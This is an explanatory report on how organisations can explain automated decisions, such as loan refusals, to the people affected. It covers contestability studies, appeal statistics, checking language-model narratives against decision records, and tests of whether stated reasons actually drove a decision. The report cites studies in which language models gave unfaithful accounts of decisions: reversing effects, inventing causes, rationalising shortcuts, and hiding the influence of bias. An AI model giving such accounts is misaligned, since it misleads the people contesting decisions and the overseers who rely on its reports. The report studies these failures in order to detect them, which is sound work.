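A letter listing every fact and threshold might still not explain to Petrie why the lender cares about twelve months in a job. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people want to know whether a decision is right as well as what caused it. Weights and scores cannot show whether it is right, so the organisation should state the norms and values that guide its use of the system. Kolářová and Schmude expect this to help people decide whether to accept or contest a result, and through which channel. They also expect it to make designers and deployers answer for their choices.

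Kolářová and Schmude want these statements to set out norms rather than mechanics, give more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. One of their examples concerns a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, until its deployment stopped in 2020. The example gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong classification could harm a jobseeker. Another example lists the agency's ethical principles, and they acknowledge that it could use a companion sheet on whether the agency followed those principles. They wrote a position paper and did not test the designs on readers.

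Still, a stated purpose could help someone like Petrie. Suppose the lender insists that its records are correct because its rule counts from the date of the current contract. If the letter gives the reason for the rule, which is that people new to an employer lose their jobs more often, she can reply that a new contract after three years with the same employer carries no such risk. This is the same kind of argument as Yaojun's, but she can make it without special knowledge.

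The purpose given for a rule has to come from the lender's policy, because a language model could write a plausible rationale for almost any rule. Kolářová and Schmude expressly exclude justifications that a system generates to rationalise a single decision. They also expect a stated purpose to make some unfavourable decisions easier to accept, so an invented purpose could discourage a justified complaint.

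### What people say they need

In 2019 the Australian government invited comments on draft AI ethics principles that included contestability. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that used terms such as "contest", "appeal" or "redress". The submitters disagreed about whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to others, such as accountability. Most assumed it would work much as it does for human decisions, through internal review, an ombudsman or the courts.

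Several submissions treated an explanation as a necessary step before a challenge but said little about what it should contain. They were clearer about the process. A person has to know that a decision has been made about her and that she can challenge it, and she needs a clear route to a review. Some submissions also called for ways to contest the training data or the design of the system, or to bring class actions. Most of the submissions came from universities and companies, as Lyons and colleagues point out, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect than of what affected people want.

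In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) surveyed 267 members of the public. Each read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, which gave the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals. They also varied whether a bank employee checked cases where the algorithm was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the refusal. In one version, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would reconsider the case. In another, a new human reviewer would make a new decision using the original information.

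Explanations made participants rate the information as much fairer, and accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings left after setting aside the other factors. The chance to contest made participants rate the procedure as much fairer, and accounted for about 14% on the same measure. Yurrita and colleagues found no effect of human oversight. That result may depend on the form the oversight took, since *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports a later study in which human intervention raised perceived fairness.

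Participants felt that Kim had little say, even with a right to contest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 with no way to contest, −0.81 with the right to object and add information, and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. All of these ratings measure how fair a process looks. No participant had to find an error or write an appeal, and Kim's bank was fictional, so an untrue explanation might have scored just as well.

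In a smaller preliminary study, researchers showed 58 people five types of explanation for a refused home loan and asked which two would best help the applicant know what to use in a challenge. A combination of factor weights and counterfactuals received 29% of the choices, weights alone 21%, and counterfactuals alone 17%. This fits Huang and Grote's doubts about relying on counterfactuals alone, although the participants were only predicting what would help. When asked what they would contest, 28 participants named the factors or their weights, and 10 named the use of AI itself.

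Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors, seven each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI. Each read a mock letter from their own city, warning that the city had found their home to be an illegal holiday rental. The letter mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, gave six weeks to object by telephone, and pointed to a website for details of the AI system. It did not give the grounds for the finding. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024.

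All 21 participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The researchers then showed them a list of factors with scores, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. The list did not satisfy them. One participant said, "Don't give me these numbers," and asked which rule they had broken. The complaint is fair, because a street code is not an allegation that an owner can admit or deny. Many participants also wanted to see the policy behind the decision, which supports Kolářová and Schmude's argument.

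Participants' interest in how the system worked varied with their knowledge of AI. People who knew little about AI mostly did not want the details, because they could not see how to use them in a challenge. Those who knew more asked about the data, and only people with experience of AI fairness expected to use information about the model. Some participants began to question the system itself when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, since it is hard to prove that something did not happen. Many wanted help from an independent third party, and participants widely agreed that correcting the system's mistakes should not be their job.

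The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited the small group of participants partly through personal contacts. But the findings suggest that it makes sense for a letter to start with the concrete reason and the rule, and to offer technical detail to anyone who asks.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Data from American health insurance show how often people challenge decisions and succeed, though the figures depend heavily on what one counts. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) uses federal data on plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the government's insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about three in every thousand. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, although its counts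 work out at 63%, so roughly a third of appeals succeeded. Patients took only about 4% of the upheld denials to an independent reviewer.

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults between July and October 2025. Of these, 21% reported that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. About half of them appealed. When the refusal came before treatment, 30% of those who challenged it got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for different care, and a third got nothing. When it came after treatment, 33% of those who challenged it had their bill reduced or cancelled.

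The gap between three in a thousand and one in two arises partly because the federal data include duplicate claims and paperwork errors that a patient may never notice, while survey respondents remember the refusals that mattered to them.

Appeals against refusals of prior authorisation appear to succeed more often. Becker's *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*, reporting KFF's analysis of 2025 figures, gives success rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in marketplace plans, and describes appeals as rare overall. The share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

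In the Commonwealth Fund survey, people who did not appeal often thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or did not know whom to contact. A denial letter can address all three concerns in a few lines, and an insurer could include the share of its appealed denials that are overturned. Explaining the reason for a denial may take more work. In the federal data, the most common category of reason that insurers reported was "other", at 36%. Patients may have received more detail than the regulator did, but a letter that gave only "other" as the reason would leave them nothing specific to dispute.

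### What Petrie's letter must contain

A letter can do most for someone whose file contains a wrong fact, and least for someone who suspects discrimination, who will usually need to test counterfactuals or get outside help. To support a challenge, Petrie's should contain:

- Who or what made the decision. In her case, a rule system refused the application and no employee reviewed it.
- Every ground for the refusal, here her debts and her time in the job, and whether each was enough without the other.
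- The facts the lender used and where it got them. Her existing payments should appear creditor by creditor, so that she can spot the loan she has repaid. The letter should also give the start date on file and the document it came from.
- The calculation behind the 45% figure, and the limit under each rule. For the employment rule, the letter should also state that the lender counts from the date of the current contract.
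- The purpose of each rule, in a sentence taken from the lender's own policy.
- What would have changed the result, with a clear statement that she had to meet both conditions.
- Anything she might wrongly suspect, such as the missed credit card payment, so that she does not spend her appeal on it.
- How to test a correction. She should be able to have the lender rerun her application with several facts changed at once, and to learn how many such requests she may make.
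- How to contest the refusal: whom to contact, the deadline, who will review the case and when she will hear. The letter should name the evidence that would help, such as a closing statement for the old loan and a note from her employer, and tell her where to find independent advice.

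## Writing the explanation from the record of the decision

A lender can give Joan Petrie the grounds, figures and limits she needs only if it has them on file before anyone drafts the letter. When a language model explains a decision it did not make, the deployer therefore first collects a record of how the decision was made. The deployer gives the model this record, along with restrictions on what the letter may contain, and then checks every sentence of the draft against the record.

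### Collecting the record

The contents of the record depend on who or what made the decision. A rule system can log each rule that led to the refusal, the figures it tested, the limit it applied, and whether that rule alone was enough to refuse. It should log these at the time of the decision, because the rules or the data may have changed by the time Petrie asks for reasons. A lender with only a few rules may not need a language model, since standard paragraphs with gaps for the figures would produce an accurate letter.

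When an official makes the decision, her notes are the record, and she has to write them before the model drafts anything. If they say only "work experience not accepted", any further reasons the model gives will have no basis in the record. Better notes give the requirement, the document she read and what was missing from it. American agencies have another reason to insist on detailed notes, because under *Chenery* a court will hold them to the grounds in the letter.

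A scoring model has no rules to log. The deployer can instead compute feature attributions, which estimate how much each fact about the applicant moved her score. The deployer should also rerun the model with some facts changed to find out what would have reversed the result, because attributions do not show that.

### What an attribution table contains

Suppose Petrie applies to a second lender, whose scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will fall behind on the loan. The lender refuses anyone at 20% or above. The average estimate is 12%, and Petrie's is 27%. An attribution method divides the difference of 15 percentage points among the facts in her file.

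The most widely used method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It adds the facts one at a time and measures how far each one moves the estimate, which depends on the order. If Petrie's debts come first, they raise the estimate from 12% to 20%, and her short time in the job then raises it to 28%. If her short time in the job comes first, it raises the estimate to 18%, and the debts then raise it to 28%. The debts add 8 points in one order and 10 in the other, so SHAP gives them the average, 9. Her short time in the job adds 8 points or 6, for an average of 7.

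With *n* facts, SHAP averages over all *n*! possible orders, which is 24 orders for four facts. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for fact *i*, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts. The last bracket is the change in the estimate when fact *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. The attributions and the average always add up to the applicant's estimate, so the lender can check that a table is complete.

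| Fact in Petrie's file | Effect on her estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Debt payments of $1,050 a month | +9 points |
| Seven months in her current job | +7 points |
| No savings account with this lender | −4 points |
| Missed card payment fourteen months ago | +3 points |

A correct narrative of this table might read:

> Our scoring system estimated a 27% chance that you would fall behind on this loan, and we refuse applications at 20% or above. Your debt payments of $1,050 a month raised the estimate most, followed by your seven months in your current job. A missed card payment fourteen months ago raised it a little. Having no savings account with us lowered it.

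A model can get the direction of an effect wrong:

> You also have no savings account with us, which counted against you.

Most readers would believe this, because savings usually help a borrower. Petrie might open an account before she reapplies, which probably wouldn't help her and could raise her estimated risk.

It can also get the order of importance wrong:

> The main reason was your short time in your current job. Your existing debts also played a part.

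Petrie might now wait for her first anniversary in the job and leave her debts alone.

Or it can invent a cause:

> You have changed jobs often, which suggests that your income may be unstable.

The file contains one start date and nothing about earlier jobs. This error is the hardest of the three to catch with software, because a program that matched the sentence to "seven months in her current job" would find the right fact with the right direction and accept the sentence.

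### How often models make these errors

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposed early automated measures for such narratives, and later work from the same university, Antwerp, builds on them. The largest set of results comes from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026). The researchers trained scoring models on four public datasets and took 100 unfavourable decisions from each: refused loans, denied promotions, compulsory remedial classes and law school rejections. Five language models then explained every decision using its three largest SHAP values. A sixth model, which could not see the SHAP values, extracted the claims from each narrative for comparison with the record.

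| Model | Facts stated correctly | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the model presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the decision against her. The two small models did this with more than half of the helpful facts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In the promotion data, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that employers prefer longer experience.

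In the same data, these errors affected women more often than men. GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important fact in 37% of the women's narratives and 70% of the men's. Changing the employee's stated sex or age made little difference, because the experience figure triggered the errors, and 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had one to five years of experience.

Models also invented causes when the record listed none. For a third of the students, the three largest SHAP values all pointed towards passing. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B presented these students' strengths as weaknesses, and wrote to students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The researchers had assigned remedial classes to anyone with a 10% or greater chance of failing, so the low threshold was probably the main reason for these decisions. A deployer can prevent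 some of these errors by sending the model the facts that counted against the person, even if their SHAP values are not among the largest, and by requiring the letter to explain the threshold.

The percentages in the table are per fact, and a letter contains several facts. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had DeepSeek-V3 write 100 narratives covering four facts each. The model got 99% of the values, 96% of the directions and 90% of the positions in the order right, yet 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. He and Martens picked the worst of four runs, so 31% is on the high side for that model.

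There is less evidence on narratives of counterfactuals. In Feustel, Rach and colleagues' *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, nine experts and eleven laypeople compared answers from an OpenAI model with fixed templates, for credit and diabetes decisions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the factual correctness of the model's counterfactuals at 3.68 and the templates' at 4.49. The gap was much wider for SHAP values, 2.35 against 4.55, partly because the model misread a description of a bar chart whose axis the designers had flipped. The exact scores are unreliable, because the experts agreed poorly about correctness and there were only five answers of each type. Laypeople generally preferred the model's answers, even for SHAP values, where its errors were worst. A deployer that chose its letters by customer preference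 would therefore probably choose the less accurate ones.

Good writing is not evidence that an explanation is useful either. Lukassen and colleagues used language models in place of lay readers to judge how far off an energy forecast was. The models answered correctly 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given a narrative of the kind that had scored well for quality. The difference is small enough to be chance, and people might respond differently.

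### Instructing the model and checking the draft

The prompt should contain the record, an explanation of what the numbers mean, and as little else as possible. Van den Bulck and colleagues told their models that the scoring system had not used the students' health. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poorer health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome. Leaving out facts that the decision did not use removes most errors of this kind, but it can cause others in a weak model. When the researchers withheld sex, age and health from the promotion prompts, GPT-4o mini misstated another fact, whether the employee had outside job offers, in 20 of 38 cases, up from 6.

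Even a true statement can do harm if it takes space from the rest of an explanation. In law school rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that race and gender had played no role. Under the 250-word limit, narratives with this assurance covered less than half as much of the applicant's wider profile as those without it. A deployer that wants to include the assurance can print the same sentence in every letter, outside the word limit.

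To check the draft, He and Martens have a language model read it and fill in a form with the value, direction and rank of each fact. Ordinary code compares the form with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch, and the writing model revises the draft. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing both the reading and the writing, the number of narratives with reported errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Most models gained little from further rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed more explicit feedback. It left 14 faulty narratives when the report gave only the type of error, and 5 when the report also gave the correction.

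Editing for style at the same time undid much of this. He and Martens added another agent to suggest ways to improve the text's flow, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with 25 or 28 faulty narratives, depending on the design. The suggestions included grouping similar facts, which broke the order of importance, and reversing an effect to fit common sense. Editing for style should therefore come before the last check against the record.

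Some of the reported errors were false alarms, usually because the draft used words such as "slightly" and "minor" and left the order unclear. Petrie would find the order unclear too, so the letter should state it outright. Missed errors are a greater worry. He and Martens inspected the narratives their checker flagged, but not the many it passed. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared 100 of their checker's forms with the narratives by hand and found 94 entirely correct. A deployer should have staff read a sample of the letters that pass.

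These checks also leave some sentences untested. One of Claude Sonnet 4.6's loan refusals scored 100% for values, directions and order. It told the applicant that a low account balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments", although the record contained a number and no mention of concerns. It also advised borrowing less, because the amount was nearly double the average among approved applicants. But the amount did not have one of the three largest SHAP values, and nothing in the prompt showed that a smaller loan would help. To check every sentence, the deployer has to match each claim to an entry in the record and delete any claim that has none. Advice should come only from counterfactuals that the deployer has tested on the system that made the decision.

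For those, *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) has the model list the old and new value of each changed fact alongside its narrative. One of the paper's measures counts an explanation as correct only if every change is right, which suits a case like Petrie's first refusal, with its two conditions. But the measure compares the list with the record, and a model can get the list right and still make a mistake in the narrative, so the deployer has to check the narrative that the person will read.

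### Whether to use language models for this at all

Munch and Bjerring (2024), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, worry that the expense of explaining automated decisions to patients could undermine the case for a right to explanation. Even a hospital that can compute attributions still has to pay a specialist to interpret them for each patient. Munch and Bjerring propose that medical experts write explanations of many sample diagnoses, for readers with different needs, and that the hospital train a language model on these explanations together with the SHAP values.

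Munch and Bjerring think this could work, but that it would raise serious ethical problems. Patients who are good at putting questions into words would get more out of the system, and they tend to be people of higher socioeconomic status. The model might leak confidential data or fabricate explanations, and Munch and Bjerring expect its errors to be harder to anticipate than a doctor's. They suggest that people check the highest-stakes explanations and a random sample of the rest.

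The Antwerp results are somewhat more encouraging on this last point, because many of the errors follow a pattern. They tend to occur where a helpful fact sounds harmful, or where the largest attributions all favour the person, and software can pick out those cases for human review. However, one of the safeguards Munch and Bjerring suggest, checking explanations against published medical research, could miss these errors. It would show whether a statement is medically sound but not whether it describes what the algorithm did, so a plausible falsehood would often pass. Their sample explanation also calls the size and density of a tumour "key considerations" without telling the patient whether they pointed towards a benign result, which she needs to know.

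Cost is a poor reason to choose a weak model. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that institutions with less money will send less faithful explanations, since the two most expensive models in their study made the fewest errors. But at the prices they list for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2,000-token prompt and a 400-token letter would together cost about 0.6 cents (a token is a word or part of one). Privacy is a better reason, because an organisation can run a small model on its own computers without sending applicants' files to outside companies.

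Pasquale and Malgieri, in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, oppose a different use. They imagine an agency that scores disability claims by how closely their wording resembles that of past successful claims. The score comes with no intelligible reason, so the agency trains a language model on old written decisions and has it write one. They object that the result would be "a plausible imitation" of past explanations, written to fit a decision already made. A claimant who was refused would then be contesting reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal.

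Pasquale and Malgieri would let agencies use automated scores to approve claims quickly. In one group of about a million applicants for American disability insurance, 36% were approved at first and 59% eventually, so more than 200,000 people waited for benefits they were due. Since nobody has reason to contest an approval, Pasquale and Malgieri would replace individual explanations of approvals with audits and a general account of the system. They would never let automation deny a claim that passes a very low threshold of plausibility.

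Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the language model receives. Munch and Bjerring's model translates attributions that another program has computed, and a deployer can check its work. Pasquale and Malgieri's model receives the claim, the result and past decisions, but no information about how the score was produced. Their objection is right for that arrangement, however well the model writes. They also argue more generally that a system that predicts the next word cannot reliably identify the grounds of a decision. This is too strong as an argument against translating a record, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of directions right.

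A conflict remains where an agency has attributions for a score but the law requires a judgment. In Pasquale and Malgieri's example, a claimant might lose 25 points because she can walk 300 feet with a walker. A letter could report those points accurately without establishing whether she can work, which is the legal question. They argue that describing the scoring cannot justify a decision that the law requires to be made on other grounds. They seem right about benefits, and an official should decide such refusals. American credit law, by contrast, requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored, which a checked narrative of attributions can supply.

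Pasquale and Malgieri also argue that writing out the reasons can show a judge that she has misread a statute, and that she loses this chance if she is given a fluent draft that supports her first impression. An official who has to write down her grounds before the model drafts the letter keeps at least some of the chance to catch her own mistakes.

### When the model itself made the decision

If a language model decided Petrie's application, the lender has her file, the answer and perhaps a chain of thought, but no log of rules or table of attributions. Someone can still check that her debt payments are $1,050 and that the lender's policy contains a 40% limit. Neither check shows that the debts or the limit affected the answer.

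Asking the model to explain its decision does not fill the gap. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) compared the factors that models' explanations implied were influential with the factors that changed the models' answers in tests. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias, and some on medical questions were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that when leading models described changes to the input that would reverse their own predictions, the changes nearly always did so but were usually far larger than necessary. Such a model might truthfully tell Petrie that it would have approved her if she had no debts and ten years in her job, but she would learn almost nothing about how close she had come to approval.

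Munch and Bjerring's proposal does not cover this case, because it depends on attributions from a separate program. Pasquale and Malgieri's objection to reasons written after the decision applies almost unchanged. A lender that wants letters it can check therefore has good reason to leave the decision to rules or a scoring model. If it uses a language model anyway, it has to create the missing record by changing facts in the application, rerunning the decision, and noting which changes alter the answer.

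## Testing whether the stated reasons affected the decision

If a language model both decides Joan Petrie's application and writes the reasons, her lender can test whether those reasons affected the decision by changing something in the application, rerunning the model and comparing the answers. The simplest test needs only her file and a way to rerun the model. Others need a set of similar applications or hundreds of runs of the same one, and a few need access to the model's written reasoning or internal activity. All of these tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, so an explanation can pass even if the model misapplied the lender's policy.

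### Editing the cited fact and asking again

Suppose the model's stated reasons for refusing Petrie's application are her seven months in the job and her $1,050 in monthly debt payments. The lender copies her file, changes only the seven months to three years, and submits the copy in a new session so that the model has no access to its earlier answer. An approval would suggest that her time in the job affected the decision. Another refusal would show very little, because her debts alone might be enough to cause a refusal.

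The lender should therefore change each cited fact alone and then both together, with many runs of each version. The results might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Version of Petrie's file | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 |
| Three years in the job | 29 |
| Debt payments of $800 a month | 30 |
| Both changes | 3 |
| Unrelated sentence added | 30 |

Editing either reason alone did not change the decision, but editing both together did, which shows that both reasons affected it. The test includes an unrelated sentence to check that the model is not just reacting to a change in the file.

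Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether the reasons models gave for medical answers had affected those answers. Six models answered 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and cited clinical concepts as reasons for each answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer in only 23.3% of cases. The share was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong.

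Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach a correct answer through a shortcut and then rationalise it. That may be right, but exam cases usually contain several signs of the same illness, so the answer may stay the same when one sign is deleted because the others remain, just as correcting Petrie's start date leaves her debts. The score therefore cannot distinguish a reason that had no effect on the answer from one of several sufficient reasons.

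Unstable answers, by contrast, raise the score, because every change of answer is counted as an effect of the deletion. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six models, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question, so chance variation might account for much of its 28% score.

Some reasons also have no matching line in the file. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o mini cited DiGeorge syndrome, its own diagnosis of a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The printed case never mentions the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted when they tested that reason. A lender testing a reason such as "unstable income" would likewise first have to establish which facts in the file the phrase referred to.

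Even a clear pass shows only that the answer depends on the fact in this particular file. It does not show how the model uses the fact internally or whether the fact would matter as much for another applicant.

### The study of rejected candidates

Refusals are often based on something missing, such as proof of income. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such reasons by supplying the missing fact. The candidates were encyclopaedia entries about subjects such as films and their directors, not job applicants, so the results are only indirect evidence about hiring or lending.

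In each test, a model read a question and four or six short profiles, chose one as the answer, and named a profile it had ruled out and what that profile lacked. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then asked again under five conditions:

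- with nothing changed;
- with a sentence supplying the missing fact in the rejected profile;
- with an unrelated sentence of similar length in the rejected profile;
- with the sentence supplying the missing fact in a third profile, which the model had not mentioned;
- with the unrelated sentence in that third profile.

The added sentence said that the director had died in 2010. This was untrue of the film's director, but the model's only stated objection was that the profile omitted the information. When the sentence was added to the rejected profile, the model switched its answer to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence as its reason. It kept its original answer in the other four conditions.

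Few cases were so clear. The main comparison used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and about 380 tests with four candidates each. In 25 tests, the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and the unrelated sentence did not. In 7 tests, the unrelated sentence moved the choice and the missing fact did not. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26, and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the study's twelve comparisons.

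So the two sentences led to the same result in more than nine out of ten tests. This does not show that most of the stated reasons were false, because a candidate can lose because it lacks one fact and still not be the best choice once that fact is added.

The result did not replicate in three other open models, where the counts were 10 against 6, but that part of the study may have been too small to detect the effect. All three models also derive from the Qwen family, so the six models represent only about three independent lineages. When Rastogi gave the original three models six candidates instead of four, the counts were 32 against 15, a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction.

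The strongest result came from adding a sentence unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, there were 36 tests in which the model switched to the rejected candidate when the sentence was added to that profile, but did not switch to the third candidate when the same sentence was added to the third profile. The reverse happened in 9 tests. One likely explanation is that the rejected candidate is the runner-up, so a small change can push it into first place. A loan application near the borderline could be affected similarly, so the lender needs to test an unrelated edit for comparison.

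The sentences that supplied the missing fact were also more natural text for the models than the unrelated ones. In the third of tests where the two kinds of sentence were most alike in naturalness, the main odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi therefore treats the result as a bound on the effect and does not claim to have established the effect.

About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. A lender can find these errors by comparing the explanation with the file, without rerunning the model, so it should do that first.

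Rastogi also found an error in the software that extracted the models' choices from their written answers. In 17.1% of the answers Rastogi could check, an early version recorded the candidate the model had just rejected as the one it chose. With that error left in, six of the twelve comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four. A lender can reduce the risk of such errors by requiring the decision in a fixed format and having someone read a sample of the answers.

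### Predicting the model's decisions on changed cases

Petrie cannot rerun the lender's model, so she has to predict from the letter what the model would decide if she applied again with different facts. A faithful explanation should help her do that, a property researchers call simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it with other language models as the observers. An observer sees a case, the tested model's decision and a second case that differs slightly. It predicts the decision on the second case, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The tested model then decides the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right. The score, called normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is:

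NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the lender prepares 100 altered versions of Petrie's application. Without the explanation, an observer predicts 70 of the decisions correctly, and with it, 79. The explanation has added 9 correct predictions out of a possible 30:

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

A score of 1 would mean that the observer got every prediction right with the explanation, and 0 that the explanation brought no overall benefit. If the observer had got only 64 right with the explanation, the score would be −0.20. The score is calculated from totals, so it can hide mistakes that the explanation introduced. For example, the observer might have corrected 14 mistakes after reading the explanation but made 5 new ones.

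Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and the two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. Five observer models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. The observers' accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Averaged over the models, NSG ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

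Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger commercial ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men, although a reader who relied on its explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't swerve.

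Some of the errors come from randomness in the tested model, which no explanation can remove. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfectly informed observer of Qwen3-32B could reach an NSG of 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

A good score is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitute explanations still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the model being explained. Most of the score therefore seems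 to reflect how models in general judge such cases.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

The researchers took most of their cases from real conversations, where a single phrase can cause an answer. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two inputs. When they trained models to explain such behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the specific claims in them were often wrong.

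The form of the input may explain much of the contrast with the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose cases consisted of a few labelled facts. Petrie's loan application resembles those cases. A disability claim or a letter supporting a visa application contains far more wording that might affect a model, so the favourable results are a poor guide for such documents.

### Comparing the effect of each fact with its place in the explanation

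Matton's approach is more direct but requires running each case many more times. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or test results, and writes versions of the question with one concept removed or changed in each. The tested model answers every version repeatedly. The method then measures how much changing each concept shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite that concept as an influence.

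For a decision with two outcomes, the shift can be the difference in refusal rates. If a model refuses Petrie in 90% of runs when she has been in her job for seven months and in 60% when she has been there for three years, her time in the job has an effect of 0.30. Matton uses a less intuitive measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also increases as the two sets of answers differ more. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the citation rates, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

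One medical question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these results for three of the concepts:

| Concept | Effect on answers | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

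The explanations always cited her vital signs, which had little effect on the answer. Across all the concepts in the question, the correlation between how often the explanations cited a concept and how much it affected the answer was −0.27. The average correlation over 30 medical questions was 0.30 for this model, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the older GPT-3.5. On 30 questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, the averages were higher: 0.62, 0.56 and 0.75, respectively. All three models are now well out of date, so the method is more useful to a lender than the scores.

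Matton sampled 50 answers to each version of a question. A case with ten concepts, each removed once, would therefore take 550 runs, including 50 on the original question. Pooling results from similar questions makes the estimates steadier, but it relies on the assumption that related concepts have effects of similar size throughout the dataset. The method also depends on the second model removing the chosen concept without changing anything else.

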